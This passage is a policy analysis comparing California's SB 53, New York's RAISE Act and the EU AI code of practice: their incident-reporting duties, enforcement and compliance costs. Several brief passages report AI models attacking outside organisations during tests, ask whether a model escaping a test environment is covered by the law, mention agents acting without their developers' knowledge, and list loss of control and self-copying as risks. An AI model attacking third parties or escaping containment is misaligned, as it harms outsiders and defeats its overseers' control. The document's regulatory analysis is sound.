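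Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who raised a concern, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors, except those whom the employee has accused. This chapter defines a critical safety incident slightly more widely than the rules for reports to Cal OES do, because it covers foundation models below the compute threshold and includes weight theft that causes only property damage. An employee might therefore be responsible for risks that the company would never have to report.

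### How New York's law differs

New York's law covers the same four kinds of incident as California's, and its rules on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements are nearly identical. One difference is that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in its framework, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, suggests that the different verb may signal a slightly greater expectation that companies put their plans into practice, but doubts that it makes a substantive difference.

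The deadline for incident reports matters more. New York gives developers 72 hours, a fifth of the 15 days that California allows. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If a company has such facts on 3 March but only finishes its investigation on 20 March, its New York report is due on 6 March. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, which the law does not define, so the report there could be due on 18 March or, if discovery means confirmation, as late as 4 April. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies not to assume that a report can wait for final confirmation.

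The reports go to a new office inside the New York Department of Financial Services, or DFS, which has more power than Cal OES. It can adopt rules to implement the Act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as information about the aftermath of an incident. Cal OES can make rules only to designate equivalent federal reporting systems. New York's requirements could therefore grow without a new vote by the legislature, which makes the law easier to update and its future cost harder to predict.

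The DFS office also has more control over what it receives and shares. A developer needs the office's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly. The office can share both these summaries and incident reports with other government bodies, whereas California's clause on sharing mentions only incident and employee reports. A developer that follows a designated federal rule must send New York a copy of each incident report when it files with the federal authorities. The office's own yearly reports begin in 2028 and may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, along with recommended changes to the law.

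New York requires large developers to register, and California does not. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's running costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts, and lists its main owners. For a privately held company, these are everyone who holds a stake of at least 5% or has held one in the past five years. The company must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if the model changes owner or the information changes materially. This resembles a licence, but the Act gives the office no power to refuse a filing because it considers a model dangerous.

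DFS divides the full cost of administering the Act proportionally among the large developers. New York taxpayers should therefore pay little, but the Act doesn't cap the total. A company that fails to file its statement, or to correct false information in it, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing, which comes to $365,000 over a full year. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) contains the same provision. For other violations, the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million for each later one. The final text provides only for money penalties, although Gluck's chart also lists court injunctions.

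The Act contains no whistleblower protections. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

| Duty | Who owes it | What sets it off | California | New York | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large developers | Calendar; any material change | Yearly review; changes public within 30 days | Same | Public, with redactions |
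| Transparency report | All frontier developers; risk summaries from large ones only | Release | Before or at release | Same | Public, with redactions |
| Internal-use risk summary | Large developers | Calendar | Every 3 months, or a schedule the developer sets | Every 3 months, or a schedule the office accepts | State office, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | State office, in confidence |
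| Warning of imminent danger to life | All frontier developers | Incident | 24 hours | 24 hours | Police or another suitable authority |
| Disclosure statement | Large developers | Calendar; change of ownership or details | None | Every 2 years, or on a change | DFS; names of filers are public |
| Share of regulator's costs | Large developers | DFS assessment | None | Proportional share | DFS |
| Whistleblower protection | All frontier developers; anonymous channel at large ones | Always in force | Yes | None in the Act | Managers, Attorney General, federal authorities |
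| Ban on false statements | All frontier developers; wider for large ones | Always in force | Good-faith exception | Same | Not applicable |
| Maximum civil penalty | Large developers | Violation | $1 million each | $1 million, then $3 million each; $1,000 a day for filing failures | Not applicable |

New York began setting up this system in the last weeks before the Act takes effect. The DFS office, DIGIT, is meant to become a central body for digital safety, and its first task is to regulate large frontier developers, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. Its registration portal opened on 10 November 2026. The same day, Hochul launched a research centre at Binghamton University, where more than 80 researchers from across the state are to test advanced models independently, according to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI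 Research Institute* (2026). The RAISE Act does not require developers to give those researchers any access.

A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Large developers have to register by 1 January 2027. The National Law Review reports that under current DFS guidance, internal-use summaries are due 30 days after each calendar quarter ends. If the first quarter covered is January to March 2027, the first summaries are due by 30 April.

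### Duties that follow the calendar and duties that follow events

Some of these duties recur even if a company does nothing new. Large developers must review their frameworks every year, send in internal-use summaries every quarter, and in New York renew their disclosure statements every two years. Other duties arise only when something happens: a release, an incident or a material change to a framework. The difference affects how the workload changes with the pace of AI progress. For a large developer on California's default schedule, the number of documents in a year is roughly:

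documents = 4 internal-use summaries + releases + framework changes + incidents

Under California's law, a company that makes six releases, changes its framework once and has no incidents produces 11 documents, four of which are regularly scheduled summaries. If it stops releasing models and doesn't change its framework, it still produces those four summaries and carries out its yearly review. New York adds four more summaries, which may largely repeat California's, and one disclosure statement every two years. A single transparency report on the company's website can serve both states.

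The count doesn't measure effort, since a report on a new model may take far more work than a quarterly summary. It also leaves out continuous obligations, such as following the framework and keeping the whistleblower channel open. Smaller frontier developers have almost no work on a fixed schedule. In California they must inform covered employees of their rights, either with a permanent notice at work or in writing once a year, and nearly all their other duties apply only when they release a model or an incident occurs.

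Companies also control some of the events that trigger reporting. A developer chooses when to release a model, so it can postpone a transparency report by keeping the model for internal use. It also helps to define which modifications are substantial.

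## What the EU code of practice requires

In Europe the same companies must do more than describe their risks, because the AI Act also obliges them to reduce those risks.

The Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Under Article 53, developers of all such models must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build the model into their own products about its abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on. An open licence can exempt a developer from some of the documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*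 (2026).

These duties are broad, and the voluntary code turns them into specific steps.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list. The safety chapter has no practical effect on many of the smaller signatories, because they do not build models with systemic risk. The experts who drafted that chapter assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

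Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter because, according to Outlook Business (2025), it considered the transparency and copyright rules harmful. It therefore has to prove by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on those subjects. Meta did not sign any of the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the code contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025).

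Meta's complaint has some basis. For example, the code includes a commitment to give outside researchers free model access, which Article 55 does not mention. But Meta can decline that commitment and still comply with the Act if it persuades the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. It gives up the legal certainty that signatories receive, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) explains. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, adds that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. "Forcing" is too strong, but refusing puts a company at a disadvantage. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice, and the AI Office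 will probably compare a non-signatory's methods with it.

### From a framework to a decision

The safety and security chapter contains ten commitments, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full. The first is to write and follow a Safety and Security Framework. The framework resembles California's frontier AI framework but must be "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. A signatory must complete it at least two weeks before releasing a model, give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days, and reassess it at least once a year.

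Unlike the American laws, the code requires companies to forecast when their models will reach new levels of dangerous capability. Each company's framework sorts these capabilities into tiers, and the company must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, but it must explain its assumptions. These forecasts could be very useful to a government that doesn't know how fast AI will progress. If several companies kept postponing their dates, the AI Office would have early evidence of a plateau.

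Every signatory has to examine four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or of people who make important decisions

The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

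The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable. Its risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must describe abilities the model doesn't have. A company could define a cyber tier as the ability to break into a well-defended corporate network without human help. The company must also leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and users can defeat its safeguards.

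If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model. It must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict or withdraw a model that is already on the market. California's law has no equivalent rule, though it does hold a company to its own framework. The European rule is weakened by letting each company set its own risk limit, since a lenient company could set a very high one. However, the company must justify its limit to a regulator that can test the model itself.

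Other commitments concern the company's security and management. Signatories must protect unreleased models against insiders and outside groups comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The measures include encryption, background checks on staff and isolated environments that keep a model from copying itself elsewhere. A model is exempt from these security requirements if a more capable one is already free to download. A large company can meet the code's management standard by assigning oversight of systemic risk to a board committee and monitoring of that risk to an executive who does not run research or product development.

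### The model report and outside evaluators

Before releasing a model, a signatory must prepare a Model Report for the AI Office. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and say what would invalidate that justification. This is close to the safety case that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024. The report must also include the model specification, which they also called for, and the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a model receives before a conversation begins.

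The company must also give the AI Office the evidence behind its justification, including all test results that bear on the model's systemic risks and at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. With these, an official could notice that a model scored badly on a biology test because it refused the questions rather than because it lacked the knowledge. The report also describes any discovery that materially changes the risks, such as a new way to improve capabilities, and how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months, including any use of AI in that work. An official who wanted to know whether AI was speeding up its own development would learn more from these pages than from a typical system card.

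A company should send the AI Office the report by the day of release, with no redactions except those that national security law demands. If it is acting in good faith, it can take up to 15 more business days, provided it immediately sends an interim version containing its main justification. It must update the report when events undermine that justification. It must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months, but can skip this update if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model is less than a month away.

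Independent evaluators must normally test the model too. The code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, and evaluators may need access to a version with few or no safeguards. A company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may proceed without one if it accounts for the extra uncertainty. This exception could matter a lot if qualified evaluators are scarce.

After release, the company must also give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish their findings, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The Asterisk essay had called for this kind of safe harbor.

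### Deadlines for serious incidents

A signatory must send the AI Office an initial report if its model contributed, directly or indirectly, to a serious incident. The deadline depends on the harm.

| Type of harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
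| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. The code allows later reporting only in exceptional circumstances. Companies must report the theft of a model sooner than a death, possibly because thieves can keep using the stolen model while the company investigates.

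The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the company's response. Until the incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report, with a root-cause analysis, is due within 60 days of the resolution. If a company learns on 1 March that someone has stolen a model's weights, and resolves the matter on 15 May, its initial report is due by 6 March, updates by 3 April and 1 May, and the final report by 14 July. California's law would require a report of the same theft only if someone was hurt.

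A company does not have to file a separate incident report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It may still have to review its framework or update its Model Report because of the near miss.

### What the regulator sees and the public does not

The AI Office receives far more information than Cal OES, but the code requires less public disclosure than Californian law. Signatories must publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. The code does not require them to publish incident reports.

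Secrecy lets a company show the AI Office exactly how testers defeated a safeguard, which it could not safely publish. But journalists and researchers cannot use documents they have not seen to put pressure on a company. The public loses less than it would under the code alone, because California requires the largest developers to publish a framework, though European developers below the American thresholds have no such duty.

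The value of the European documents therefore depends heavily on the AI Office. Without enough experts, the Office could receive the companies' forecasts and test samples and learn little from them. When the code appeared in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who had drafted the safety chapter praised the Office's staff but wanted many more of them: 100 in its AI safety unit and 200 for the AI Act as a whole. They said staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to follow developments at the frontier. They also asked for a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, since the code mentions protection from retaliation only as one example of a healthy risk culture.

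### Enforcement since August 2026

Until August 2026, the Commission could get access to companies' models only if the companies agreed. In May, OpenAI offered to let it examine GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

That changed on 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that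 the Commission can also have a model withdrawn or recalled in extreme cases, and that it is building its own secure test environments.

Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal information requests that the AI Office sent at the end of August. One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks. A company can face a fine for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, and the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient.

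On 9 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told dpa that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests. Over the summer, models from both American companies had attacked outside organisations during tests. Euronews reported that the two companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office considered the documents inadequate. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed the report but could not confirm it.

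The case raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. On that reading, the Commission can act only after the escape. Signatories have promised to manage risk throughout development, but it is unclear whether the Commission could punish a company for breaking that promise before its model reached the market.

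On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that information requests always come first and that investigations are also possible. The "investigation" in the October headlines was therefore probably still limited to formal questions.

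On 1 December Virkkunen took a harder line, saying that under the AI Act providers may not continue to develop, market or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission would make full use of its powers, according to Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026). Her wording closely matches the code's rule. If the Commission reads the Act itself this way, Meta and the Chinese developers would face the same rule without having signed the code.

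The EU also amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus package. A new ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images started to apply on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models still began on the planned date, and it has used them to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. It is less certain whether the package changed details of those two articles.

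### Why the code is harder to call cheap

For the American laws, the test was mainly whether the value of the information, V, exceeds the cost, C. The code needs a longer version, because it asks companies to change what they do:

V + H > C + S + D

H is the value of the harm the required safeguards prevent. C is now only the cost of preparing documents, and S is the cost of safeguards, security and outside evaluation. D is the benefit society loses when a company delays or withholds a useful model.

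D could easily be the largest cost. Suppose a new model would bring its users and its developer €5 million in benefits a day. If 20 business days of outside testing delayed its release by four weeks, the delay would cost €140 million. These numbers are invented, and a company that tested while it prepared the launch might lose no time. But even a short delay to a popular model could cost more than a year of paperwork.

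The Commission says that the code reduces administrative work compared with other ways of proving compliance with the Act. That comparison matters to a company deciding whether to sign, but a legislator deciding whether to copy the European system would also have to consider the burden of the Act's duties.

Signatories would have less of this work to do if progress stopped. A signatory can skip outside evaluation and six-monthly updates for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. Most of the security work would continue because the company would still have unreleased models to protect.

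The argument that disclosure costs little can support parts of the code, such as the incident reports and the forecasts of dangerous capabilities. It can't support the stop rule or the security measures, which have to prevent enough harm to justify their cost. How much harm they prevent depends on how dangerous future models become, which supporters of trajectory-neutral measures had hoped to avoid arguing about.

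## Estimating what compliance costs

Neither of the joint proposals for disclosure includes a cost estimate, and the few figures others have published mostly concern an early draft of the RAISE Act or different laws. Those figures are still enough to make a rough estimate and to check how wrong it would have to be before the cost stopped looking small.

### What belongs in the estimate

A company's direct costs are mostly working hours. Engineers and policy staff write the framework and the reports, lawyers review them, and managers approve them. The company may also run tests that it would otherwise have skipped. The state pays people to receive the documents and read them. Indirect costs are harder to see: a release that waits for its paperwork, a trade secret that leaks from a government office, or a lawsuit that quotes a company's own published promises. Together:

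cost of the law = (hours required − hours worked anyway) × hourly rate + extra testing + public administration + indirect costs

Subtracting the work a developer already does can greatly change the estimate. If a developer already spends 500 hours on the system card for a new model and needs another 50 to add the risk summary that SB 53 requires, the law adds 50 hours of work, not 550.

An estimate of the RAISE Act's cost should likewise exclude work that SB 53 already requires. Developers will have been subject to SB 53 for a year when the RAISE Act takes effect, so the New York law adds only a shorter incident deadline, a second set of quarterly summaries, a disclosure statement and a levy. Including the cost of writing a framework would count the same document twice. Because the two laws overlap, repealing one would save companies little while the other remained in force.

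### Asking language models for the hours

The most detailed figures come from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute. In June 2025, while the RAISE Act was still in committee, he had leading language models read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year (Rinehart 2025, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*). A full-time employee works about 2,080 hours a year, so the first-year work would take the equivalent of about half to one and a third full-time employees.

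Claude's *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, one of the answers, is near the top of both ranges, estimating 2,100 to 2,800 hours at first and 1,200 to 1,600 a year afterwards. It includes 400 to 600 hours for writing a safety protocol, 400 to 500 for lawyers and compliance systems, 300 to 400 for outside audits, 200 to 300 for record-keeping and 200 to 250 for whistleblower protection. Smaller amounts cover publication, incident reports and preparation before training.

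This is weak evidence. The items add up to only 1,900 to 2,600 hours for the first year and 800 to 1,115 for later years, so the stated annual total is almost 50% higher than the sum of its items. The page also carries a notice that its content is unverified.

The bill has also changed, and New York's final Act requires no audits and contains no whistleblower protections. Removing those two items from Claude's list leaves 1,400 to 1,950 hours initially and 540 to 755 hours in each later year. But the list has no entry for the quarterly summaries or the disclosure statement in the final Act, and it includes time for documenting tests but not for running them. It also doesn't subtract the work that companies already do. Rinehart quotes Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill, as saying that it "will not require many changes" at the vast majority of AI companies.

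Rinehart had tried the method earlier on a proposed federal rule that would have required developers of advanced models to report to the Commerce Department every quarter. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer at an affected company. Their estimates for the first year were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. The department expected 5,000 hours a year across the industry, or 333 per company if 15 companies had to report.

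Rinehart looked at the federal rule and two Californian privacy regulations and concluded that official projections may be too optimistic. The evidence from the federal rule is weak, because ChatGPT's figure was below the official one and Grok's was close to it. Official figures are also a poor benchmark. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. It found one paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Testing the method properly would require timesheets from companies that had complied.

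Rinehart calls these estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check, which is fair. He is less persuasive when he treats the models' disagreement as a sign of how unpredictable the RAISE Act would be, because the disagreement probably has more to do with the models than with the law. Their highest first-year estimate for that bill was 2.6 times the lowest, but for the federal rule, which required little more than a quarterly survey, it was four times the lowest.

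People with an interest in the federal rule thought the official cost estimate was far too low. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department so. Peko Wan, who runs a company that helps shops accept cryptocurrency, put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer.

### What governments spend

In August 2025, California's Department of Justice expected to spend about $1.1 million on SB 53 in the first fiscal year and $2 million a year after that, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations. The money would pay for outside consultants and eight staff to set up the reporting system, review incidents, investigate and enforce the law. The department said it could not do this work without new funding. A further $2.5 million was for planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster proposed in the same bill, and should not be counted as a cost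 of disclosure.

The committee reviewed the July 2025 version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General and started audits in 2030. The final law sends the reports to Cal OES, which may need fewer lawyers but has to find people who understand frontier models. The committee could not estimate the cost of whistleblower cases, though it noted that an hour in a courtroom costs about $1,000. Even if the total cost were three times the estimate, the state would spend only $6 million a year.

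New York will charge developers for the cost of its DFS office. If the office spent $2 million a year and eight developers split the cost equally, each would pay $250,000. If it spent $10 million and only five developers split the cost, each would pay $2 million. An estimate should count this money only once, either as a public administration cost or as a cost to companies.

Europe's costs are harder to estimate because the Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act dates from 2021, before lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models, so it contains no figure for models with systemic risk. California's estimate works out at $250,000 per post, which allows a guess at Europe's public costs. At that rate, the 100 people the code's drafters wanted in the AI Office's safety unit would cost $25 million a year, and the 200 they wanted for the whole Act would cost $50 million. Companies'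 costs, which include outside testing and security, could be far larger.

### From hours to a share of revenue

For a cautious estimate of one company's paperwork, take the top of Claude's range and assume that an hour costs $200:

2,800 hours × $200 = $560,000

The rate is low for a partner at a large law firm but high for in-house staff. Rinehart reports that the economists who assessed California's privacy rules used $42.67 an hour for compliance officers and $100.61 for lawyers.

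A cost of $560,000 is 0.11% of revenue for a large frontier developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and about 0.003% for a company with $20 billion in revenue.

If "small" means less than 1% of revenue, the cost to the smallest large developer would still be small even if the estimate were more than eight times too low. If the estimate were fifty times too low, that company would spend $28 million, or 5.6% of its revenue, which is not small. But spending that much would mean 140,000 hours of work, or about 67 people working full time, and it is hard to see how two disclosure laws could keep that many people busy at a company of that size.

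An error that large is more likely to come from the formula's other terms than from the hours. Developers don't need either state's approval to release a model, but they must publish a transparency report by the day of release. A company that tends to publish test results weeks after a launch, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have to finish its report sooner or delay the launch. Suppose a new model would add $100 million a year to the revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. A two-week delay would cost that company $3.8 million, about seven times the cost of the paperwork.

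Legal risk could also cost companies more than the paperwork. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Plaintiffs can compare a company's published safety promises with its conduct. But consumer-protection law already forbids misleading the public, so only part of this risk should count as a cost of disclosure laws.

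The table puts these terms together for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Apart from the 2,800 hours, the figures are invented.

| Cost in one year (illustrative) | Favourable case | Unfavourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Added hours, at $200 each | 1,000 hours: $0.2 million | 2,800 hours: $0.56 million |
| Tests it would not otherwise run | None | $5 million |
| Share of New York's office | $0.25 million | $2 million |
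| Delay to a release | None | Two weeks: $3.8 million |
| Legal risk | 1% chance of losing $1 million: $0.01 million | 10% chance of losing $20 million: $2 million |
| Total | $0.46 million | $13.4 million |
| Share of revenue | 0.09% | 2.7% |

In the unfavourable case, paperwork is about 4% of the total cost, so doubling the hours spent on it would barely change the total. Extra testing is the largest item. It is also where the American laws give companies the most discretion, because they require a company to describe its assessments but set no standard for them. New tests may be both the main cost and the main benefit of the law at a careless company, while a careful company already pays for them.

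The table leaves out exposed secrets because there is no sensible figure for them. California exempts confidential filings from public records requests, but that does not protect them from hackers, and each additional state that receives the filings is another place they could leak from.

### Smaller developers and open models

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that the burden falls hardest on start-ups. Writing for the firm in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) say that large companies have hundreds of lawyers, while many start-ups lack even a general counsel. They cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which profits fell by 12% at small companies and by less than 5% at large ones.

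That comparison is a poor fit because Europe's privacy law reaches ordinary small businesses, whereas a start-up becomes a frontier developer only by training a model with more than 10^26 operations. As calculated earlier, that takes 29 days on 100,000 chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $139 million. If the lighter duties for developers below the revenue threshold took 300 hours, they would cost $60,000, or 0.04% of the cost of the training run.

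Perault and Ramaswamy's stronger objection is that duties focused on catastrophic harm could draw a small developer's staff away from routine safety problems that affect more people. The $200 hourly rate captures the full cost only if the company can hire extra help. If only its own safety researchers can write the documents, 2,800 hours is about 7% of a 20-person team's working year.

Developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, raised separate objections. The AI Alliance campaigned against the RAISE Act before the governor signed it. It objected to requiring developers to report unauthorised use of released weights within 72 hours, to covering smaller models distilled from frontier models (trained on their outputs), and to banning the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk".

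The amendments of March 2026 resolved most of these objections. New York adopted California's approach, which requires disclosure but sets no standard for releasing a model, and unauthorised access to weights now counts as an incident only if someone dies or is injured. A developer of an open model must still report a catastrophe caused by a copy on someone else's computer, but the 72-hour deadline starts only when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. One of a16z's objections still applies. A developer in Texas that forbids the use of its open model in New York can't enforce the ban, so it may still come under New York's law.

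### The cost of a patchwork

Business groups worry more about facing different laws in each state than about any single law. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) argue that a company operating nationwide is effectively bound by the strictest state's law. They count more than 1,100 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025 and cite compliance costs of nearly $16,000 a year for a small business in California.

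The $16,000 figure is for California's privacy, cybersecurity and automated-decision rules. The essay's forecasts of lost jobs come from a model of Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination. Neither figure covers SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which impose no duties on the coffee shop that Crenshaw and Richards use as their example.

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, produced a much larger figure, estimating that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the estimate uses the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it doesn't measure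 what removing two or three frontier laws would save.

The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Congress that laboratories cannot afford 50 different training runs, and that a model trained to satisfy one state will differ from a model trained to satisfy another (*Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, 2025). This would be a serious problem if states dictated how to train a model. But California and New York require documents about the model, and one training run can supply the facts for any number of documents. Frazier's constitutional argument, that only Congress may regulate frontier development, does not depend on the cost.

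The cost of duplication depends on how similar the laws are. Suppose complying with the first state's law takes 2,800 hours and each further state adds 150 hours for its own forms and deadlines. Ten states would then require 4,150 hours and cost $830,000, or 0.17% of the smallest large developer's revenue. If the ten laws had nothing in common, they would require 28,000 hours and cost $5.6 million, or 1.1%. Copying other states' laws is therefore the cheapest answer to the patchwork objection, and so far states have tended to do it. A Utah bill that failed in 2026 used California's compute and revenue thresholds and its 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

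The libertarian Reason Foundation also sees aligning state laws as the solution. Its *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for covering few companies, drawing on existing standards and not requiring approval before release. It cites Michigan as an example of how states could diverge, because a bill there would cover any company that had spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model, regardless of compute.

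Reason also worries that companies will have to file quarterly summaries when nothing has changed and that the filings will bury useful information. At 40 hours each, four summaries cost only $32,000 a year. The larger loss would be the time officials spend reading them.

Courts may also have to weigh these costs. Under the dormant Commerce Clause doctrine, a state may not place a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California rule on how farmers raise pigs, although the dissenting justices put its cost at $290 million or more. Ten developers spending $560,000 each would spend $5.6 million in total, about a fiftieth of that. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that a pork producer could avoid the cost by not selling in California, but that an open-model developer doesn't really have that choice.

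### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could end the duplication through preemption, which means passing a national law that overrides the state ones. The Senate rejected a cruder form of preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then acted without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of 11 December 2025 directed the Attorney General to form a task force to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The Justice Department set up the task force in January. According to an internal memo described in CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, the task force would argue that state laws unconstitutionally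 regulate interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations or are otherwise illegal.

None of this relieves a company of its duties under state law. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force's creation alone cannot displace a state law. In April 2026 the department joined a lawsuit by xAI, but that suit challenged Colorado's discrimination law, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Colorado replaced that law in May, before any court had ruled on it.

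In March the White House had asked Congress for a national standard, arguing that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" (quoted in Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to write risk plans before releasing new models and report critical safety incidents to a federal centre, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

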